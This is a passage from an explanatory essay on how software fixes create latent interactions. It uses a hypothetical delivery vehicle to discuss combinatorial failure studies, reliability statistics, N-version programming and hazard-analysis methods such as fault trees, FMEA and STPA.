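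Counting events in order suits some of the accidents better than counting distinct inputs. On Qantas Flight 72, both false spikes came from the same unit, so someone counting distinct inputs could record one condition and miss the 1.2 seconds between the spikes. Kuhn and his co-authors warned in 2004 that testing combinations of values may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events.

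Yuan and colleagues also looked separately at 48 catastrophic failures, in which most or all users lost service or some of their data. In 92 per cent of these, compared with 25 per cent of the other failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it wrongly. In about a third of the catastrophic cases, the problem was a crude mistake, such as an error handler that was empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later.

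Error-handling code runs only after something else has gone wrong, so a bug in it stays hidden until then. The delivery timer is code of this kind, since it controls what the vehicle does after losing the picture. A tester can expose such a bug sooner by causing the first error on purpose. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

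### Why the share falls with order

Part of the explanation is probably that many decisions in code depend on only one or two variables. In their 2019 slides, Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decisions in avionics software and found that the number of variables in each followed much the same distribution as the number involved in faults in untested software. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) built a model on assumptions about the decisions in code and the proportion of combinations that testing covers. Its results closely matched the recorded failures.

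Counting the variables in each decision can understate how many conditions a failure requires. In an example from NIST, a program checks whether pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, checks whether volume is above 300. Each decision has one variable, but a mistake in the inner branch causes a failure only when both conditions hold. Other conditions never appear in a decision, as at AT&T, where the software had no branch for two messages arriving within a hundredth of a second.

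Testing and use also remove the easy faults first, because a fault that needs only one common value will probably cause a failure early and get fixed. The remaining failures should need more conditions on average, so released products should have a larger share of high-order failures than products under development. Kuhn and his co-authors expected this in 2004 but found no clear difference. The medical devices had been on sale, yet nearly all their failures needed only one or two conditions. That comparison is weak evidence either way, because a pump and a NASA database differ in much more than their stage of development.

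A less reassuring explanation is that failures needing many conditions have had fewer chances to occur. A hypothetical system has 100 faults at each order from one to four, where a fault's order is the number of conditions it needs to cause a failure. Each condition holds in 1 per cent of uses, independently of the others. The chance that a fault of order k causes at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − 0.01^k)^N. The table gives the expected number of faults that users will have met.

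| Uses | One condition | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 63 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 100 | 100 | 63 | 1 |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 | 63 |

After 10,000 uses, about 61 per cent of the known faults need one condition, 38 per cent need two and fewer than 1 per cent need three. This resembles the pattern in the medical devices, even though this system has as many four-condition faults as one-condition faults. The example is artificial, and real conditions are neither equally common nor independent. But it shows that limited exposure alone could make recorded failures fall steeply as the number of conditions rises, even if faults that need many conditions are not rare in the software.

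This also matches what developers see in practice. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes components that work for months, then suddenly produce errors when many more people start using the application. New customers bring combinations of values that no earlier customer had.

### The failures nobody counted

Researchers can only classify failures that occurred and someone diagnosed. In the medical-device study, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough detail to count the conditions involved, and many manufacturers gave the cause only as "software error". Wallace and Kuhn's main result is that 106 of the other 109 failures, or 97 per cent, needed at most two conditions. The share across all 342 could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if all 233 needed more than two, to 99 per cent, if none did.

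Neither extreme is likely, but the missing cases probably aren't typical. A manufacturer can easily describe a failure it can reproduce by changing one setting, but may have nothing to write except "software error" about a failure it saw once, under conditions that never returned. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, compared simple bugs with Mandelbugs, which depend on at least one indirect factor and are generally much harder to reproduce. Their analysis suggests that Mandelbugs need more conditions to cause a failure.

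The medical data also leave out the worst outcomes, because none of the recalls in the study followed a death or serious injury. They therefore exclude the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Some of those overdoses depended on how quickly the operator corrected an entry on the screen.

The biases run in different directions. For the browser and the server, the researchers sometimes could not tell whether a condition in a bug report was necessary or just happened to be present. They counted it when in doubt, so some of the failures at orders five and six may be of a lower order.

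Kuhn and colleagues' 2019 slides describe a case in which researchers didn't have to wait for failures to turn up. NIST had written 36,626 tests of how browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of a chosen set of values. The researchers then tried much smaller sets of tests. A set that covered every pair of values produced 27 failures, and so did a set that covered every group of three. The set that covered every group of four produced all 72. So 45 of the 72 failures appeared only when the tests covered groups of four, a much larger share than in the medical devices. This is only one example, though, and several of the 45 may share one underlying fault.

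The upper limit of six is uncertain too. None of the 438 medical and NASA failures needed more than four conditions. Even if they were a random sample of all such failures, the true share above four could be as high as 0.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a NIST web page last updated in 2024, is slightly more definite and gives the range for "all or nearly all failures" as one to six factors.

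Interaction order is only a rough guide to how often a failure will happen. Two of the pump's four conditions were a charged battery and an unchanged time setting, which are presumably normal for the pump. A four-condition failure like that could be more common than a one-condition failure that needs an extremely unusual value. Estimating the frequency requires knowing how often the conditions occur together, which none of these surveys measured.

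### How often fixes are faulty

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied fixes for post-release bugs in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system. Depending on the system, at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Of the incorrect fixes, 43 per cent caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. The rates of incorrect fixes are minimums, because a fix would count as correct if nobody had yet noticed its fault.

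Fixes for concurrency bugs were incorrect most often, 39 per cent of the time. A concurrency bug depends on the timing of two tasks that run at once, such as two programs updating the same record. Programmers often fix one by adding a lock, which makes the second task wait until the first has finished. But if each task holds a lock that the other needs, both wait forever. This deadlock occurs only with certain timing, so it can be a latent interaction.

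The researchers also found that 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files concerned. Inexperience may well be to blame, but checking that would require knowing what share of the correct fixes also came from newcomers.

An incorrect fix doesn't always create a new danger. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways a fix can be bad. It can have poor coverage, so that some inputs still trigger the old bug, or it can cause disruption, breaking something the program used to do right. The delivery timer has excellent coverage and rarely causes disruption. A latent interaction is always a disruption, so a survey that counts both kinds together overstates how many known faulty fixes are latent interactions.

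In three open-source Java projects, Gu and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9 per cent of all bugs. This is consistent with the higher figures from the operating systems, because Yin and colleagues divided by the number of fixes, whereas Gu and colleagues divided by the number of bugs, most of which were unrelated to an earlier fix.

Wallace and Kuhn also put 6 per cent of the 342 recalls, or about 20, under "change impact", meaning that nobody had properly worked out what a change would affect. In some of these products, working functions disappeared over several upgrades, or a defect from at least two versions earlier came back. The real share of failures that came from changes is probably higher, because Wallace and Kuhn classified some faults by content instead of origin. For instance, they filed an incorrect change to a counting routine under calculation.

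They report the causes and the numbers of conditions separately, so their paper doesn't show whether the change-related failures needed more conditions than the others. Yin and colleagues and Gu and colleagues don't give an interaction order for each faulty fix either. Multiplying a rate of faulty fixes by NIST's share of high-order failures would be a poor substitute, because faults that come from fixes may have a different distribution. Developers usually test a fix against the original bug and rerun the old tests, which would remove many of the simple faults and leave those that need several conditions at once.

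### Changes as a cause of industrial incidents

Outside pure software, safety engineers tend to quote a figure from *Out of Control*, a guide first published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 1995. For the guide, the HSE analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and assigned each to the stage where its main cause arose.

| Stage of the main cause | Incidents | Share |
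|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

Changes made after commissioning, the work of bringing a new plant into service, were the second-largest category, but they accounted for only seven of the 34 incidents. If the 34 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent. The HSE itself advised care in generalising from so few incidents.

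The table also gives each incident only one label, even if it had two causes. For example, when engineers change a plant without writing down what the new arrangement must do, both the change and the poor specification are causes. Some of the 15 incidents attributed to specification could therefore resemble latent interactions more closely than some of the seven attributed to changes, which may not have involved any coincidence. The table is good evidence that changes deserve attention but, like the accident reports, it can't show how often a change leads to an incident.

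### Whether fixing does more harm than good

Yin and colleagues' figures, of up to one in four, come closest to the chance that a fix is faulty. They are high enough to justify caution in approving fixes, but they don't show that developers would do better to leave bugs alone. Suppose a company makes 100 fixes, each of which prevents ten failures a year, and 20 of them introduce a new fault. The fixes prevent 1,000 failures a year, so the new faults would have to average more than 50 failures a year each before the company was worse off. If the 20 faulty fixes also failed to cure the original bugs, the threshold would fall to 40.

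A fault that needs a rare coincidence will seldom cause close to 40 failures a year, so most fixes with latent interactions would look worthwhile if every failure counted equally. That includes the delivery timer, which prevents several needless stops an hour. If one collision is as bad as a million needless stops, however, the timer does net harm once it causes more than one collision for every million stops it prevents. The company can get the number of stops from its records within a week, but it would have to estimate the number of collisions before any had happened.

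## Why testing and service hours rarely reveal a joint condition

To estimate how many collisions the delivery timer will cause, the company has to know how often the two dangerous conditions coincide. Most picture losses are too brief to matter, but suppose that in 1 hour in 1,000 the camera has one long enough to delay braking dangerously and short enough for the timer to ignore. Suppose also that the chance of a person stepping out at the critical moment is 1 in 10,000. If the two are independent, meaning that a loss doesn't change the chance of a person stepping out, the chance of a collision in any one hour is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. A fleet that drives a million hours a year can then expect an average of one collision every ten years.

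Low sun could make this estimate badly wrong because it dazzles both the camera and people, who may step out without seeing the vehicle. The general formula is P(loss and person) = P(loss) × P(person, given a loss). If low sun raises the second factor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fleet will have ten collisions a year.

The company's engineers could make this mistake even if they had measured both conditions accurately. Suppose the sun is low in 1 per cent of driving hours and both conditions occur only then. To match the overall averages, a loss would have to occur in 1 low-sun hour in 10, and the chance of a person being there at the critical moment would have to be 1 in 100. Even if the two had no further connection, they would coincide in 1 low-sun hour in 1,000, or 1 hour in 100,000 overall. Multiplying the averages would give an answer 100 times too low.

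A trial before release would probably miss the problem. The company could expect only 0.1 collisions in 10,000 hours of driving, even at the higher rate, so it would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. If the test drivers worked only around midday, they would see none however long they drove.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

If collisions happen independently at a rate of p per hour, the chance of driving n hours without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. An assessor can rule out a rate with 95 per cent confidence if that rate would give less than a 5 per cent chance of no collisions. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, or about 3. After n hours without a collision, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

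Supporting a rate below 1 in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, which is thirty years for this fleet. One collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The test is also hard to pass. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10 million has a 95 per cent chance of hitting somebody within 30 million hours. It would need to be about 28 times safer than the target to have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record.

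These figures assume that the software stays the same. If the company updates it every month, each version drives only about 83,000 hours, and a month without a collision supports no claim stronger than 1 collision in 28,000 hours. A fleet driving 100 million hours a year could drive 30 million hours in under four months. But it would drive them on public streets, and at a rate of 1 collision in 10 million hours, it would hit three people on average.

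A clean service record can also include failures that nobody noticed. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a thoroughly tested type of military aircraft, with dozens in service. When engineers recorded extra data for a weapons test, they found that all the aircraft's computers failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft kept flying through the interruption, and the pilot didn't notice.

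### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who install duplicate parts have much the same problem when they assume independence. If each of two pumps fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 demand in a million. But a flood or a badly written maintenance procedure could disable both.

The beta-factor model allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every copy. For two identical parts that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly ((1 − β)p)² + βp. If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 5 per cent, the first term is about 0.9 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. Shared causes account for nearly all the risk, so adding a third identical part would barely reduce it.

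Analysts need past failures to estimate β, and a new design has few. The model also doesn't apply directly to the delivery vehicle, because losing the picture and encountering a pedestrian are not failures of identical parts. The relevant figure for the vehicle is the probability that a pedestrian is present when the picture is lost.

With identical software, β can be close to 1, because two copies that receive the same input produce the same error. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a China Airlines A330 that landed in Taipei in June 2020. Its three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

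The A330 software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known failure of this kind. By the rule of three, that many flights without a failure supports a rate below about 1 in 2.9 million flights. That limit is too high to make a single failure over the same number of flights surprising.

Ashmore and colleagues also mention an outage at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where recent changes had exposed an old software fault. The fault shut down the main flight server and then its backup, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

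### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One possible defence is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. If the programs fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

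Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program.

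Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the individual failure rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused multiple failures if the programs had failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

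Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is false at limited precision. Others remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

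Separately written programs can fail on the same input because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers don't copy from each other or make identical mistakes. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a given input, two such programs both fail with an average probability of E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. Assuming independence gives only the E[θ]² term, which underestimates joint failures unless every input is equally hard. The same arithmetic applies to the low sun, which makes some hours more dangerous than others.

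Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the students in it had followed no prescribed development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said UCLA's own experiment had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The students' programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were available. UCLA had counted few identical faults in the code, but independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, and different faults can make them do so.

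A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, then collected the same type of data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the team reached the same conclusion. The NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, contrasts software with hardware, where failures from wear are independent enough for duplication to work well.

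The reply shows convincingly that nobody can now assume independence without evidence, but it doesn't show how strongly failures would coincide in professionally developed software. Knight and Leveson said in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs, and Ashmore and colleagues note that the research they reviewed used students or hobby programmers. Ashmore and colleagues also cite a 2006 study of over 36,000 programs from a programming website, in which extra versions helped less as the programs became more reliable.

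Voting still helped in the 1986 experiment. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million, so a safety calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

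Interest in N-version programming has returned now that language models can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Programs from the same model may well share mistakes because they come from the same training. Experimenters would therefore need to count coincident failures again.

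### Why longer operation does not solve the problem

Multiplying separate estimates is attractive because each condition is much easier to measure than the coincidence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why this doesn't save any testing. For two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]

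If A and B are independent, P(A and B) equals the product P(A)P(B). To show that the difference between the two is small enough to ignore, testers have to measure P(A and B) itself, which takes about as long as measuring the failure rate they wanted. For the delivery vehicle in low sun, the product is 1 in 10 million and the difference is 99 in 10 million.

In one example, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no coincident failure. Testers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

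Measuring failure rates directly is impractical for the most critical systems. If a flight computer is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy running at that failure rate would take over a million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Accelerated simulation can add hours, but only under the conditions its designers thought to include.

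Developers might instead extrapolate from how failures become rarer as they fix bugs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time increased nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. By then developers had fixed the faults that caused frequent failures, and later fixes removed faults that rarely caused failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

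This makes late fixes hard to justify. Removing a fault that causes one error in 5,000 years barely improves reliability, whereas a bad fix can make the software much worse. Most models of how reliability improves assume that fixes are perfect or average out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical software because the possible harm from a bad fix is "unbounded". They think the only way to become confident that a fix introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

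Even a long run without failure gives limited reassurance. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50% chance of surviving another t hours.

Operation alone cannot prove that such systems are safe enough, but this does not mean they are unsafe. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

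### How much of the old record carries over

The delivery company may think that the old software's safety record should count toward the new version, since most of the vehicle is unchanged and the old version may have driven for years without hitting anyone. Regulators accept related arguments. In the United States, a medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before.

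Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated the value of such a belief in assessing reliability. They assume that both versions do the same job in the same environment, and that the tests of the new one are independent, represent real use and reveal no failures. In their basic case, the assessor has confidence 1 − *a*, where *a* is the doubt, that the old system's probability of failure on each demand was no higher than *p*. The assessor also has confidence *c* that the new system's probability is no higher than the old one's.

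An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a complete probability distribution for the failure rates of both systems. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every distribution that fits the two judgements and takes the worst result. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is 1 − (c − a)(1 − p), provided c is greater than a. After n clean tests, it is the highest value that any z above p can give in this formula:

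[(c − a)p(1 − p)^n + (1 − c + a)z(1 − z)^n] / [(c − a)(1 − p)^n + (1 − c + a)(1 − z)^n]

Here z is the failure probability of a new system that is less reliable than hoped. A very high z would be more harmful but would probably have caused a failure during the tests, so the worst case is an intermediate value.

For the delivery vehicle, each hour can count as one test. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old version's collision rate was at most one per 10 million hours, the formulas give these worst-case expected chances of a collision per hour.

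| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Before any driving | After a million clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 in 100 | 1.4 in 10 million |
| 50% | 51 in 100 | 3.9 in 10 million |
| 10% | 91 in 100 | 13 in 10 million |
| 1% or less | Certain | Certain |

The figures before driving are implausibly high because a worse vehicle might, in principle, crash every hour, which a modest amount of driving rules out. The rule of three, which ignores the old record, gives a limit of 30 in 10 million after the same million hours. That is a 95 per cent limit and the table gives averages, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a well-founded belief that the new version is no worse can clearly replace a lot of driving.

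The results in the table cannot fall below 1 in 10 million, however long the vehicle drives, because both versions might have exactly that rate. To get a lower result, the assessor needs some confidence that the old version was much better than the limit, or even free of faults. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, 10,000 tests without a failure leave the worst case at 0.001. Adding 50 per cent confidence that the old system was perfect lowers it to 0.000037.

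Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to give the new system the old one's entire probability distribution and then update it with the new tests, even when assessors are certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose the old system was either excellent or terrible. If assessors consider only the same two possibilities for the new one, failure-free tests soon rule out "terrible" and leave "excellent". But an improvement on a terrible system may be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many tests. In another of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new one, the worst-case expected failure probability is about 26 in a million, while reusing the old distribution gives about 9 in a million.

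Much therefore depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of nobody who has estimated it in practice. For bug fixes they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. The surveys' finding that up to about one fix in four was faulty doesn't give a better value, because a faulty fix can still reduce the total failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a new component can meet its specification and still make the system worse, as the delivery timer did.

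The value of c also depends on what counts as a failure. If the company counts needless stops as well as collisions, the new version fails far less often and c is close to 1. If it counts only collisions with pedestrians, the timer prevents none and can cause some, so c is close to 0 and the last row of the table applies. In that case, neither the old record nor the million clean hours improve the worst case, and the company can use only the rule of three.

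Later work relaxed the model's assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive limits from failure-free tests without that assumption. This matters for vehicles because a thousand midday hours on the same street may reveal little more than the first hundred. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this research.

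The old record is more useful for estimating how often the conditions coincide. The old vehicle stopped whenever it lost the picture, so people could step out unharmed during a loss, and the camera would record them in the road when the picture returned. A million hours would include about 1,000 losses of the dangerous length. If a person stepped out during 1 in 100 of them, the records would contain about ten such cases, enough to warn the company before it installed the timer. Finding none would support only a rate below 3 in a million hours. A million clean hours with the timer would give the same limit, but would expose people to the new risk. The company could use the old record this way only if it had kept the recordings and someone had thought to look for people in them.

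## Finding latent interactions by analysing the design

The delivery company's old recordings can show how often people step out while the picture is gone, but only if someone thinks to check. Engineers have several methods for finding such dangers in the design, before the changed vehicle drives on a street. The dangers a method can find depend largely on whether the analyst starts from an accident, a broken part, a command or the change.

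### Fault trees

A fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards to its causes, which are joined by AND gates if all of them must occur or by OR gates if any one is enough. Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* describes two kinds of result: the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, and the accident's probability or frequency. Each such combination is called a minimal cut set because, if any one of its events is removed, the rest are not enough to cause the accident.

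The tree below covers the case where a person steps out 3.5 metres ahead of the delivery vehicle. The vehicle travels at 5 metres per second and needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.2 seconds.

- **The vehicle hits the person** (AND)
  - A person steps out (P)
  - The vehicle does not brake in time (OR)
    - The brakes fail (B)
    - The software misses a person in plain view (R)
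    - The vehicle loses the picture and keeps going (AND)
      - The picture drops out for more than 0.2 seconds (L)
      - No stop order comes in time (OR)
        - A software fault blocks the order (S)
        - *New with the fix:* the timer is still running (T)

Without the new line, and with × for AND and + for OR, the tree is:

P × (B + R + L × S) = PB + PR + PLS

The old vehicle therefore had three minimal cut sets: {P, B}, {P, R} and {P, L, S}. A lost picture led to a collision only if a software fault also blocked the stop order.

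With the timer, the last branch becomes L × (S + T). The timer runs for one second after the picture disappears, far longer than the 0.2 seconds available, so T is true whenever the picture drops out just as the person appears. The branch therefore simplifies to L, and the whole tree to PB + PR + PL. The new cut set {P, L} replaces {P, L, S} because the collision can now happen without a software fault.

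Suppose the old stop order failed once in 10,000 losses. With the earlier rates for losses and pedestrians, and assuming independence, this branch would have caused a collision once in 100 billion hours. The timer raises the rate to once in 10 million hours.

The calculation is easy once the timer is in the fault tree, but an analyst who lists only failures may leave it out, because a timer that is still running is working properly. Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, a report for the FAA, note that hazard analyses under the main aviation guideline usually leave out software and people. They think software failures should stay out of fault trees because nobody can justify a probability for them. Ericson (1999), in slides on fault tree analysis, includes software, people and procedures among the things a tree can cover.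 This disagreement matters little for the timer, because its one-second delay is certain and needs no probability estimate.

Ericson also advises analysts to update the tree as the design develops. If the company had kept its old tree and only confirmed that the new software was reliable, it would still have seen {P, L, S}, perhaps with an even lower probability than before.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

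Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Analysts list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, then trace each failure upwards to its effect on the whole. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, then began to use fault trees more.

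A worksheet for the changed delivery vehicle might include these entries.

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Loses the picture briefly | The vehicle drives on |
| Camera | Loses the picture for good | The vehicle stops after a delay of one second |
| Timer | Runs out too early | The vehicle stops needlessly |
| Timer | Never runs out | The vehicle drives on with no picture |
| Brakes | Fail | The vehicle cannot stop |

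A timer that never runs out looks like the most serious new failure, so the engineers might add a backup timer, which wouldn't help a pedestrian in the road. The worksheet lists the brief loss of picture but not the pedestrian, because a pedestrian isn't part of the vehicle and stepping into the road isn't a component failure.

Examining two failures at a time wouldn't necessarily help. NASA's guide to FMEA for software gives sample ground rules under which analysts consider pairs of component failures for catastrophic hazards but dismiss groups of three as not credible. An analyst following them would combine a lost picture with failed brakes but not with a pedestrian, because a pedestrian isn't a component failure.

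An alert analyst could still catch the problem by applying another of NASA's sample rules, which is to judge a hardware failure by its worst potential effect. The worst effect of driving without a picture is hitting someone. But the camera's entries date from before the fix, when any loss of picture made the vehicle stop. The camera hasn't changed, so the engineers may see no reason to look at those entries again. "Often fixes introduce more errors," the guide warns, and it tells analysts to check after corrective changes that these haven't, alone or together, created a new way for something critical to fail.

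The guide also directs analysts to look beyond broken parts. For example, they should ask what the software does when the same data arrive twice within a short time. AT&T's engineers needed to ask a similar question about messages from a recovering switch. When developers say that something can't happen, analysts should check whether it is impossible or only unlikely. According to the guide, the work is tedious and depends on how well the analyst knows the system.

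### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach in their handbook, analysts begin with the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Each controller, whether a person or software, relies on a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

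Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the vehicle's braking with the one-second rule.

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The software doesn't brake during a 0.8-second loss, and a person steps out |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on an empty street with a cyclist close behind |
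| Given too early or too late | The picture is gone for good, but the software waits a second before braking |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The picture returns for an instant, the software releases the brakes, and the picture disappears again |

The engineers in the last example may not have considered a camera that fails intermittently. If the timer restarts each time the picture returns, a camera that loses the picture for 0.9 seconds out of every second would never make the vehicle stop, and the vehicle would drive without a picture 90 per cent of the time. The filter on Qantas Flight 72 had a similar weakness, since it could handle one false spike but not a badly timed second one.

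STPA analysts find such cases because they have to specify the context in which a command would be unsafe. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a computer that orders a car to shift into park while it is moving, where "while it is moving" is the context. For the delivery vehicle, the context includes the pedestrian, who has no entry in the FMEA worksheet.

Analysts can also wrongly discard a latent interaction at this stage, because it can easily look impossible in practice. In a Japanese note on the method, 向山 (2025) recommends listing combinations of command, type of problem and situation almost mechanically, to reduce gaps and bias. Analysts may then drop a combination that is logically possible but plainly cannot occur in practice, as long as they record why. A later engineer can then at least check that reason when the design changes.

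Some requirements conflict only when two circumstances coincide. Wilkinson, Leveson and colleagues describe a train that must not move with an open door and must let passengers out in an emergency. These requirements conflict if an emergency happens while the train is moving. They argue that STPA would reveal this conflict early and lead to a further requirement that the train stop in an emergency.

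The thrust-reverser accidents described earlier are the kind that STPA is meant to prevent. In Warsaw in September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in a crosswind on a wet runway, touching down on one side first. Its software checked for 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In slides about the accident, Thomas (2018) says the reversers would not deploy for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons, which helps the software detect a light touchdown but leaves less margin against detecting a landing that hasn't happened. The new threshold therefore needs to be checked with the same four questions as the original rule.

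STPA is weaker on faults inside the code. A list of unsafe commands might lead an analyst to ask about two messages that arrive close together, but it would not reveal AT&T's misplaced "break" or an old error that builds up until the vehicle stops. The search for scenarios also leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. In his 2025 slides, Thomas repeats a complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc", and he proposes a more formal structure so that reviewers can find gaps.

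It is hard to say how much more STPA finds than the older methods. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls her approach more effective, less expensive and easier to use. The handbook reports that in some comparisons the analysts had not been told about an accident, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good test because the analysts cannot rely on hindsight, but the claim comes from people who developed the method and teach it.

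Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results when applied to a car's forward collision avoidance system. But this was a case study of one system, and differences between analysts can easily hide differences between methods. A more useful experiment would give many separate teams the same design and proposed fix, with a latent interaction known only to the organisers, and count how many teams using each method found it.

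### Change impact analysis

Change impact analysis starts from the fix. Engineers keep a record of dependencies, including which parts exchange data and which tests and safety claims rely on which behaviour. When they change a part, they mark everything that depends on it, then everything that depends on those things, and so on, and re-examine all that they have marked.

For the delivery vehicle, the trace runs from the timer to the stop order, the brakes and the vehicle's speed. If someone linked the stop order to the claim that the vehicle always brakes when it cannot see, the trace also reaches that claim and shows that the safety case needs updating. It can also find the old error that builds up between stops if the record shows that stopping clears it, and here change impact analysis may do better than STPA.

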